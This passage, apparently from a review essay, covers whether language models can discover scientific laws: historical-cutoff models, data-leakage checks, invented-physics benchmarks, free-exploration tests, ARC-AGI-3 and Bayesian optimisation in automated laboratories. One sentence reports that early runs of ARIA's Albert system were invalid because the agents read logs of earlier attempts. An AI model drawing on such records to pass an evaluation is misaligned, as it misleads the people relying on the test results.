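Zahavy thinks a present model could plausibly carry out the deductive part if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions, and the proofs of 2026 make this more credible. He considers the equivalence principle, which states that acceleration and gravity have the same effects locally, to be the decisive assumption. Einstein had this idea in 1907 and published it soon afterwards, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could have read it. The model would still have to get from the principle to curved spacetime and find the equations, but Hassabis's 1911 cutoff is too late to test whether it could come up with the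 principle itself. That test would need a cutoff before the end of 1907.

### Whether invention requires a body

Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle by imagining that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Zahavy also describes a physicist in a closed cabin that accelerates through empty space. Dropped objects all fall to the cabin floor at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Zahavy argues that Einstein relied on a remembered sensation to see that the two situations are the same. To give AI something comparable, he suggests simulated worlds that respond to a system's actions, such as those generated by DeepMind's Genie.

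Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, answer with a discovery that involved no imagined sensation. In 1900, Max Planck was trying to explain the light given off by hot bodies. Classical physics implied that they should emit unlimited energy at high frequencies. Planck avoided this by assuming that matter exchanges energy in packets of size

E = hν,

where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a new constant. High-frequency packets are too large for a body at ordinary temperatures to emit many of them.

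Balani and Panda also hold that induction played no part in Planck's case, since there was no suitable data to compress. But Shalyt and colleagues describe Planck's early radiation formula as an equation that fitted the data before there was a principle to explain it. Planck's case is still evidence against the idea that a scientist needs bodily experience to invent a rule, but it does not separate invention from pattern-finding as sharply as Balani and Panda suggest.

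They also summarise two replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, treating gravity as carried by a massless particle. His derivation, however, starts from quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1911. Farmer argues that some abductions consist of seeing that two separately developed structures are the same, which a diagram can reveal without any physical interaction. The equivalence principle may be an example.

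Balani and Panda's explanation is that a system abandons a rule only when keeping it carries a physical penalty. They argue that a language model with fixed weights faces no such penalty, since computing a wrong answer takes about as much energy as computing a right one. They cite results in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems became harder, while the uncertainty of their outputs barely changed. These results show that the models were poor at detecting their own errors, but they don't show that the lack of a thermodynamic penalty was the reason. The argument also covers only models with fixed weights, and even these can change their approach when a failed result enters their context.

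### Siding with the majority

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, the year the Inquisition condemned Galileo for defending the view that the earth moves around the sun. They argue that the model's output would contradict this view, because most of its training texts did.

This is plausible as a prediction about the model's usual answer. The chess models showed the same effect in principle, since always choosing the most likely move reproduces an error that most players share. Shalyt and colleagues add that later training makes the problem worse by rewarding answers that look sensible to people who hold the consensus view. Einstein worked on relativity for about a decade, and Shalyt and colleagues want AI systems that can stick with an unpopular idea long enough to gather evidence for or against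 it.

But a model's usual answer does not show everything it has learned. To predict its training text well, the model of 1633 would also have to predict the books of Copernicus and Kepler, and tables of planetary positions, which depend on the sky rather than on majority opinion. A user could ask it which system gives better predictions, or give it Galileo's telescope observations. Most educated people of 1633 also sided against Galileo, so a model that did the same would be no worse than they were. Felin and Holweg's example shows that researchers should not judge such a model by a single question.

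Shalyt and colleagues see no fundamental limit on AI creativity, citing an unexpected move by AlphaGo and a counterexample that Anthropic's Fable found to a famous mathematical conjecture. But they wrote in July 2026 that no AI system had successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework in physics. They think having new ideas is easy but judging which ones are worth years of work is hard. Scientists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have little text to learn it from.

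### Models with a historical cutoff

Researchers cannot run the relativity test by telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge only indirectly related to the question. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. The table includes these models' scores on two sets of multiple-choice school science questions, as reported by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) in *A Language Model from 1913*. Random guessing would score about 25%.

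| Model | Text from | Weights | Amount of text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | before 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | up to 2025 | 4 billion | modern corpus | 77.4% | 51.6% |

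Michael Hla, who built GPT-1900, came closest to the test Hassabis has in mind. He trained the model further on physics texts and then used reinforcement learning to make it explain observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. The two concerning light are the radiation from hot bodies that Planck studied and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained the photoelectric effect in 1905 by proposing that light comes in packets of energy. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and he reports that a later version did better.

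The dates of the training text make such results hard to interpret. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that his standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". The model he describes as the foundation for his physics work, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, was also trained on physics texts from as late as 1904. Planck introduced his packets of energy in December 1900, and Hla says that *GPT-1905*, a related model with a 1905 cutoff, has learned about Planck's early work. If one of these models proposes that light carries energy in packets, it may be extending an idea from its training text. Hla has since built a version that uses only pre-1900 text at every stage of pretraining. But choosing which contradictions to train on still brings in hindsight, because nobody in 1899 knew which of the many unsolved problems would overturn physics.

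Talkie cannot be used for the relativity test because its training text ends 15 years after general relativity was published. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, suggest testing whether it can come up with later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines or the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. They also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text can write computer programs after seeing a few examples in Python, a modern programming language. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved only very simple ones. One prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The success is modest, but the model applied a pattern from its prompt to a kind of text that did not exist before 1931. Results improved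 slowly with model size.

TypewriterLM has a more suitable cutoff, but little of its training text is about physics. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of the text, and papers from the Royal Society about 0.1%. All three projects rely on English text, whereas much of the physics and mathematics that Einstein used appeared in German, French and Italian. None of the models therefore had access to what physicists knew in 1911.

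### How later knowledge leaks in

A historical cutoff depends on accurate dates for the text. Libraries sometimes record the wrong year, and a new edition of an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their corpus. They mention an earlier model of nineteenth-century London that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

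Researchers look for leaks by measuring how much historical events surprise a model. They take a short description of each event and convert the model's loss on it into bits per byte:

surprise = loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

One byte is roughly one letter. A 100-byte description with a total loss of 83 nats has a surprise of about 1.2 bits per byte. If a model's training data contains no text from after its cutoff, surprise should be higher for later events. Levine and colleagues found this rise when they tested Talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, while surprise stayed comparatively flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model.

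This average can easily miss an important leak. If stray documents lowered the surprise by 0.5 bits per byte for five of the 2,344 events, the average would change by only 0.001. Talkie passes this test, yet Levine and colleagues found that it had learned some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. An earlier version had also learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

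Luo and colleagues therefore also ask models to explain individual events and give the year of each. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text leaked into the training data. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the data was clean, since a small model may fail to reproduce something it was trained on. For the relativity test, one footnote mentioning curved spacetime could supply the idea that the model is supposed to invent, so researchers would have to search the corpus specifically for relativity, including paraphrases and translations.

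Later training can bring in modern knowledge too. To teach Talkie to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that it picked up some modern habits this way, and an earlier version wrote in the numbered lists typical of websites after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They took its training answers from old documents and allowed only words from the source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

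### Famous theories in disguise

Researchers can also separate reasoning from recall by disguising a discovery instead of removing it from the training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports such a test on an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights. The model received two competing explanations and had to choose the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. In one episode, it had to choose between relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, the supposed medium of light waves. An 1887 experiment had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains, Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects shorten as they move through it.

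The researchers ran each of five episodes 12 times under three conditions. The first condition used the real names. The second replaced every name but kept the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data, and the third replaced the names and removed the statistics. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Episode | Real names | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
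| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Relativity was the exception because its formulas contain 1/√(1 − v²), which is recognisable even when the symbols are renamed, so the disguise did not work. Excluding relativity, the model chose correctly in only 17 of 48 disguised trials with statistics.

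The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaved as if it was recalling the answer, not judging the theories. That explanation fits quasicrystals well, but it does not explain why the model, using the original names, got 83% right on the two invented episodes, which it cannot have read about. Meaningful names probably also help by indicating what kind of thing each quantity is. A physicist would also find theories harder to compare if "mass" and "speed" were replaced with arbitrary labels. The test is small, uses one fairly weak model and only requires the model to recognise a good theory, not invent one, but it does show that success on a famous episode is poor evidence of scientific judgement.

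### What small models can show about large ones

A failure by any of the existing historical models would be weak evidence about machine learning in general. GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder school science questions, so it is unlikely to find the equations of general relativity. Errors in the scanned text are part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software was 30% as efficient as training on text that people had transcribed. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

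But if a model with a few billion weights, trained on badly scanned books, arrived at the idea of curved spacetime without any later text leaking into its training data, it would be hard to argue that larger models could not.

Researchers can also compare small models to find out why one fails. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* includes a modern twin, which has the same design and used the same amount of training compute but was trained on recent web text. Talkie does worse than the twin on standard tests, and removing questions that make no sense for 1930 roughly halves the gap. If the twin also failed to derive the field equations from Einstein's assumptions, even though it was trained on modern physics, Talkie's size would explain its failure better than its old texts would. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of text also differ in quality and subject, and Yakura and colleagues point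 out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff.

Building a historical model as capable as today's best systems will be difficult. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Shalyt and colleagues describe an alternative in which general relativity is removed from the training data and the model is given only observations that predate the theory. Applied to a modern corpus, this would leave far more text, but traces of the theory occur in material on subjects ranging from astronomy to satellite navigation software. Training a historical model against a proof checker could also make it better at mathematics without teaching it any later physics.

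Researchers can avoid the problem of later discoveries leaking into the training text by testing models on invented physics, as in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026).

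## Simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws: finding rules by experiment

A simulator can run on any law a programmer writes, including laws that hold nowhere in nature. If researchers invent a new law and keep it private, it cannot be in a language model's training data, so the model has to find it from the results of its experiments. Training on physics still helps, because the model will start with familiar formulas and with forces that weaken with distance. But its training data does not show which formula holds in the new world or what the constants are.

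*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) creates such laws by editing real ones. It starts from 12 laws of physics and changes operators or exponents, for example turning a square into a cube. This gives 108 altered laws, each placed in three systems, for a total of 324 tasks. The model chooses the inputs of an experiment, such as an object's mass and starting speed, and the simulator returns the outcome. In the simplest system, the outcome follows directly from the altered law. In the other two, it also depends on further equations, which the model is given, so the model has to work out what the altered law contributes.

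GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, found the correct form of the law in 75.9% of tasks. It succeeded on 90.3% of the easiest tasks but only 40.3% of those that combined the most heavily altered laws with the most complicated system. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 16.7% of the latter, and every other model on less than 6%.

Random measurement noise at a level of just 0.0001 cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 12–16%. Accuracy kept falling as Zheng and colleagues added more noise, although the formulas predicted the data almost as well as before. The same problem arose with the videos of falling balls.

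Letting the models write and run programs helped the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the stronger models used programs to refine a formula that was nearly right instead of looking for a different one.

### Why intervening reveals more than watching

In these tests the model sets the inputs itself, which gives it information that passive observations don't contain. Suppose a room has two lamps, A and B, and a hidden switch that is on half the time. When the switch is on, each lamp is lit 90% of the time, independently of the other. When the switch is off, each is lit 10% of the time.

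Somebody who only watches will find that the lamps usually agree. If A is lit, there is a 90% chance that the switch is on, so the chance that B is lit is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. But if an experimenter lights A by hand, A is no longer evidence about the switch. The chance that B is lit is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, and it is the same if the experimenter turns A off.

| | B is lit when A is lit | B is lit when A is dark |
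|---|---|---|
| Watching | 82% | 18% |
| Setting A by hand | 50% | 50% |

In a second room, there is no hidden switch. A is lit half the time, and a light sensor controls B so that it is again lit 82% of the time when A is lit and 18% of the time when A is dark. An observer cannot tell the two rooms apart by watching, however long they watch. But if an experimenter lights A by hand 20 times, B should be lit about 10 times in the first room and about 16 times in the second. Statisticians write the chance of B when A happens to be lit as P(B | A), and the chance of B when somebody lights A as P(B | do(A)).

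Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of this theory, argued that a system trained only to fit observed data cannot reason about actions and experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested whether a network could nevertheless learn to experiment from records alone. They trained a transformer to imitate an expert program in simulated worlds with five variables, linked differently in each world. The expert first set each variable in turn and recorded what changed, then used the results to raise a target variable as far as possible. The network did not act during training.

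Lampinen and colleagues left out from training every world in which variable D affected variable E, even indirectly. They then let the network act for itself in worlds where E depended mainly on D. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than rules based on correlations did. The network did much worse when the researchers replaced the interventions with passive observation in both training and testing. It generalised well after seeing records with up to 1,277 patterns of links, less well after 428 and poorly after 195.

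The network was trained on records that contained interventions, though it had not made them itself, so the result does not refute the mathematics behind Pearl's argument. But it undermines the conclusion that training on text rules out learning to experiment, because scientific papers and accounts of people fixing software also contain many interventions and their outcomes.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In a word game, a player earned a reward for choosing an object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, and had to experiment to find out which property counted. After four worked examples covering two of the properties, Chinchilla could solve games that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. These worlds were tiny, and the learner already knew which variables could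 matter.

### Experiments in DiscoverPhysics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) introduces 22 worlds that differ more from textbook physics and may contain variables hidden from the model. In some, the force between particles changes over time or fades unusually fast with distance. Others contain invisible particles or a steady push in one direction throughout space. The researchers published 11 worlds and kept the other 11 private to keep them out of training data.

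The model learns that the laws may differ from those of our universe and how to run an experiment, but nothing about the law itself. It then has up to 16 rounds, in which it can do two things:

- It can release test particles, choosing where they start, how fast they move and when to measure them. In some worlds it can also choose their charge or mass. The simulator returns their positions and velocities, with random errors of about 5% in the positions.
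- It can propose a law with unknown constants, and a fitting program finds the values that best match the data so far.

At the end, the model submits a short explanation in words and a program that calculates the particles' motion. The prediction error is the mean squared distance between predicted and true positions for new particles, divided by the variance of their paths. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation against a marking scheme written by people. A run passes if its error is below 0.1 and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

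| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts | Average explanation score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

Claude Opus 4.7 passed half the worlds only when it had five attempts at each. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggests that this ability was improving quickly, and developers have since released stronger models.

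Wiemann and colleagues also measured how much the models gained from choosing their own experiments, by comparing the results with a version of the test in which the simulator picked the particles' starting positions at random. Both leading models did better with their own experiments, while the open models did about as well with either. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving as the number of rounds allowed rose from 2 to 16. GPT-5.5 was ahead with up to eight rounds, but its explanations barely improved after the fourth, while its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the constants.

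The judge may have marked some explanations too harshly. In one published example, Qwen3.5 reported an inverse-square force with a constant of about 0.16, and its program predicted the new paths almost perfectly. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it did not mention the fractional Laplacian, the operator that defines this world's force. But in two dimensions, a Laplacian raised to the power one half gives an inverse-square force with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159, so Qwen3.5 had probably found the right law.

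### From a first observation to a law

In one of the worlds, called the oscillator, a fixed particle at the origin acts on a movable one. The movable particle's acceleration towards the origin is

a = 0.8 (p₁/p₂) cos(πt/2) / r,

where p₁ is the strength of the fixed particle, p₂ is the inertia of the movable one, r is the distance between them and t is the time. The force attracts at t = 0, vanishes at t = 1, repels at t = 2 and is back at its original strength at t = 4.

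Wiemann and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 found this law in four rounds:

1. The model released particles from various positions, measured them at various times and noticed that their velocities rose and fell.
2. It chose much longer measurement times to find the frequency and form of the oscillation.
3. It concluded that the force itself depended on time, and asked the fitting program to check this.
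4. It judged the fit to be good and submitted the law.

In another run, the same model began similarly but focused on the behaviour at short times, and guessed that the force was constant in time and proportional to 1/r. It then measured only at very short times. At t = 0.1, the cosine is 0.988, so the force is only about 1% weaker than at the start, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. A request to the fitting program failed. The model moved to even shorter times and confidently submitted the wrong law in the fifth round, with 11 rounds left. A single measurement around t = 2, when the force pushes outwards, could have exposed the mistake.

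The successful run contradicts the outcome claim, at least for learning within a context. The model's weights were fixed, and it could not have learned from any text how this force varied. GPT-5.5 also solved the oscillator world in one run, and its submission gave both the period of four time units and the factor of 0.8.

### Particles that the model cannot see

Wiemann and colleagues examined every run by the two leading models in the 11 published worlds where the predictions failed. Claude Opus 4.7 read the records, including those of its own runs, and assigned each failure to one main cause.

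| Main cause of failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It did not consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Its experiments could not separate rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Its program broke down when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
| Its program did not match its stated reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| It dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| It ignored a warning sign from the fitting program | 2 | 2 |
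| It misjudged when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

Some of these were programming failures. In a world with an inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs identified the force correctly but failed on a test particle that passed through the centre, where the formula gives an infinite force.

The worlds with hidden structure were harder. One has 30 background particles of three kinds. Two kinds attract, with strengths of 1 and 3, and the third repels with a strength of 2. From far away, a test particle responds mainly to their combined pull, so a law with one average strength looks reasonable. The models submitted such a law in all ten runs. Neither model released a test particle close to a single background particle, which would have measured the background particle's strength directly. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out from the data that the strengths differed,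 then discarded the idea as overfitting.

Another world contains ten invisible particles that attract the visible ones. Claude Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. Neither model proposed hidden sources in any run, although both had surely read how astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from its pull on Uranus.

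*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports similarly uneven results. ARIA built a system called Albert, which gives copies of a language model separate jobs. One explores the instruments, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses what to test, and a fourth carries out the test. Albert had up to 24 hours in each of five worlds, which were loosely based on different sciences and had about five invented rules each.

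Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, it found every rule with Gemini and all but one with GPT-5.5. In ecology, genetics and physics, it found at most three of the five rules with either model. These figures overstate how reliably Albert finds rules, because ARIA counts only the best of three runs and does not deduct points for false rules. Some early runs were invalid because the agents had read the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA now isolates each run.

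### Exploring without a task

DiscoverPhysics and Albert's worlds give models the task of finding a law, but scientists often start from something odd that nobody has asked them to explain. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives models no research task. Its framework, LongChang, places a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and the instruction "Explore freely and report what you learn." The model can push, throw, carry and release objects for up to 100 turns, and it can design devices such as pendulums and weighing platforms.

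One version of the room follows ordinary physics, and 14 others each have one altered law. In one, a falling body's acceleration is proportional to 1/√m, so a ball with four times the mass accelerates half as fast. In another, balls swap colours when they touch.

GPT-6.1 Sol judges each report for correctness and support, and a report counts as a discovery only if it passes both checks. For correctness, the report must identify the altered law, including the objects it affects and the conditions that trigger it. For support, the recorded experiments must justify every claim in the report.

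GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs in the altered rooms (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. But scores on the separate checks show that this gap is partly due to how the models report their findings. GPT-6 Astra identified the law in eight runs and Claude Opus 5 in seven, but all of Claude Opus 5's reports failed the support check. A single unjustified claim fails a report, so a model that claims less has an advantage. The judge also comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, and no people checked its verdicts.

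GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. Nearly all its reports were well supported, but most described only part of the law. In one room, it showed that two red balls attracted each other but did not find out how the force depended on distance. Yang and colleagues also varied the conditions for this model:

| Condition for GPT-6 Astra | Law correct | Claims supported | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
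| Free exploration | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| With a task and a clue | 31.0% | 97.6% | 28.6% |
| Without tool building | 4.8% | 100% | 4.8% |
| With up to 500 turns | 14.3% | 100% | 14.3% |

In the guided version, Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the physics might be altered, asked it to identify any unusual laws and gave it a clue about the particular room. The model made discoveries in 12 runs, up from 7, and used fewer turns. When it could not build tools, it made only two discoveries. Each difference is only five runs, so chance may account for part of it. Raising the turn limit from 100 to 500 did not help, because the model stopped after about 40 turns in both cases.

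In one of the rooms, a force drives the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball for a collision test when the red ball began to move. It postponed the test, measured the delay and confirmed that pushing the blue ball restarted the pause. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but continued with its original plan and never investigated it.

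GPT-6 Astra also designed a good experiment in the room where balls swap colours. When a red ball and a blue ball collided, the red one had turned blue and the blue one red, and both had changed back at the next collision. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each was switching between red and blue regardless of the other's colour. The model made two red balls collide. Swapping would leave both red, while switching would turn both blue. Both stayed red, which ruled out switching.

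Models also reported laws that did not exist. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports because they claimed a false anomaly or gave an unsupported explanation. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile had less friction than the floor because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. A model that investigates every oddity will make more such errors unless it also designs fair comparisons.

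### Games without instructions

GPT-6 Astra does much better in ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games that come without instructions. The player has to discover by acting what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for each completed level as

score = (h/a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the score is 1%. Trying actions blindly is therefore costly even if it eventually works.

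In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%, as The Decoder reported. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Several smaller or open models still scored below 6%.

The improvement depends partly on what stays in the model's context. The Decoder explains that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a setup that discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it saved. It scored 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, even at a lower reasoning setting.

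This supports one part of Lee's argument, that a model's notes lose some of what it has learned. But it counts against his conclusion that a model with fixed weights cannot learn richly from experiments, since GPT-6 Astra, with no change to its weights, mastered unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people did.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes another way to help a model learn within a task. The model writes a small program that predicts the result of each action, and revises the program when a prediction is wrong. Once the program is reliable, the model can use it to search for a winning plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the 25 public games with this method and 13.3% without it.

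*Explore Before You Solve* (2026) argues that simple strategies can succeed in all the public games, so these games cannot measure intelligent exploration. That weakens the evidence from the 85.1% score, though perhaps not by much, because the scoring penalises wasted actions. The objection does not directly apply to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, which comes from separate games that ARC Prize does not publish. Earlier models also struggled partly because they had difficulty seeing the grid. When researchers converted five of the games into approximate text versions for *DiG-bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level.

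GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in these games is consistent with its 16.7% in LongChang. A game has a goal, and reaching the next level is a sign that the player has understood enough. The player can also win without stating the rules or knowing exactly when they apply. In LongChang, the model gets no sign that it has missed part of a law.

### Evidence that does not change the explanation

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how models use evidence in more conventional scientific tasks. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, mostly required the agent to follow a known procedure. Others required it to test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution or the resistors in a hidden circuit. The models were GPT-4o,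 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are now old.

The researchers took a sample of the agents' written reasoning and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps, for example as proposing a hypothesis, testing it or changing a belief. On 25 records, the model's labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time.

| Pattern in the agent's reasoning | Share of records |
|---|---|
| It never updates a belief | 71% |
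| It obtains a result and does not use it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| It revises a belief because evidence contradicts it | 26% |
| It tests one hypothesis with several independent kinds of evidence | 7% |

Agents ignored evidence in 60% of records even in the areas that required testing hypotheses. Some of these figures count less against the agents than others, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to abandon it, and one unused result in a long record is a minor fault. Ríos-García and colleagues also compare the agents with an ideal of scientific reasoning, not with human scientists doing the same tasks. The figures are more worrying alongside the agents' results in identifying ions and working out molecular structures, where the chance that an agent would succeed in every one of four to six attempts was below 5%.

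Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around a model cannot fix these habits. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software for 1.5%. Giving agents the opening steps of a successful run did not help with the harder scientific tasks. However, they compared only two kinds of software, which differed mainly in how the model wrote its actions. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that software can matter much more when it preserves a model's reasoning or makes it check its predictions.

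Regular checks of this kind could help with some of the failures in the simulated worlds. If a program had compared each prediction with the result, it would have flagged the acceleration that was 6.7 times too large. The model would still have had to propose invisible particles, but it would have been less likely to overlook the discrepancy.

Such checks would not have caught the error in the failed oscillator run, because a constant force did fit the measurements at short times. The model needed to test its law under different conditions before it stopped. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra left most of its turns unused in LongChang, although many of its laws were incomplete. A fixed rule could require a model to vary time, distance and mass over a wide range before submitting a law, but it would only cover variables that somebody had thought of. It would also use up many experiments, which take almost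 no time in a simulator but can take days in a laboratory. In a laboratory, an unexpected result may also come from a contaminated sample or a faulty instrument.

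## Automated laboratories: acting on physical results

Closed-loop laboratories are the real-world counterpart of the simulated worlds. Software chooses the experiments, and robots usually carry them out. Unlike in a simulation, the actual experiment may differ from the one the software chose.

A typical loop has five steps:

1. People set a goal, such as the brightest possible crystal, and supply the equipment, the ingredients and the limits on each setting.
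2. Software picks a recipe, or a batch of them.
3. Robots mix, heat or grow the samples.
4. Instruments measure the samples, and software turns the readings into a result, such as a yield.
5. The result changes a statistical model, a database or a set of notes, and the software picks the next recipe.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, ask three separate questions about any automated laboratory: whether the robots did what the software ordered, whether the result changed a belief or the next experiment, and whether the records support a scientific claim. An optimisation program can learn from experiments even if people run them by hand.

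Carrying out a procedure is weak evidence of learning. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes ChemCrow, a language model connected to 18 chemistry tools, which planned and carried out selected syntheses within an expert-designed workflow. The review also cites a 2025 study in which models that answered questions about a field well were not reliably competent at laboratory work in it.

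### One round of Bayesian optimisation

Many closed-loop laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation. A small statistical model predicts the result of every untried recipe and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. It assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so its uncertainty is greatest far from anything the laboratory has tried. A selection rule then balances good predictions against uncertain ones. One common rule picks the recipe with the highest value of

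score = m + 2s,

where m is the predicted yield and s is its standard deviation.

Suppose the model predicts a yield of 60% for recipe A with a standard deviation of 3 points, 55% for B with 10 points, and 40% for C with 12 points. Adding two standard deviations to each prediction gives scores of 66, 75 and 64. The laboratory makes B, although A has the higher predicted yield, because B's yield could be much higher than predicted.

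The measured yield of B is 70%. Measurements in this laboratory have a typical error of 5 points, so the model moves its prediction only part of the way. The new prediction for any recipe x is

m′(x) = m(x) + [c(x, B) / (c(B, B) + e²)] × (y − m(B)),

where y is the measured yield, e is the typical error and c is the covariance, which expresses how strongly two yields should vary together. For B itself, c is 10² = 100, so the fraction is 100/125 and the prediction rises from 55% to 67%. C uses similar ingredients to B, and the model gives the two a correlation of 0.75. Their covariance is 0.75 × 12 × 10 = 90, the fraction is 90/125, and the prediction for C rises to 50.8%. A is unrelated to B, so its prediction does not change.

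| Recipe | Prediction before | Score before | Prediction after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 ± 3 | 66 | 60 ± 3 | 66 |
| B | 55 ± 10 | 75 | 67 ± 4.5 | already made |
| C | 40 ± 12 | 64 | 50.8 ± 8.9 | 68.6 |

The experiment moved C ahead of A in the model's ranking, although the laboratory has made neither. Everything in this model comes from measurements, except its starting assumptions about similarity. This contradicts the outcome claim, but the model can search only among the ingredients and settings that people listed for it.

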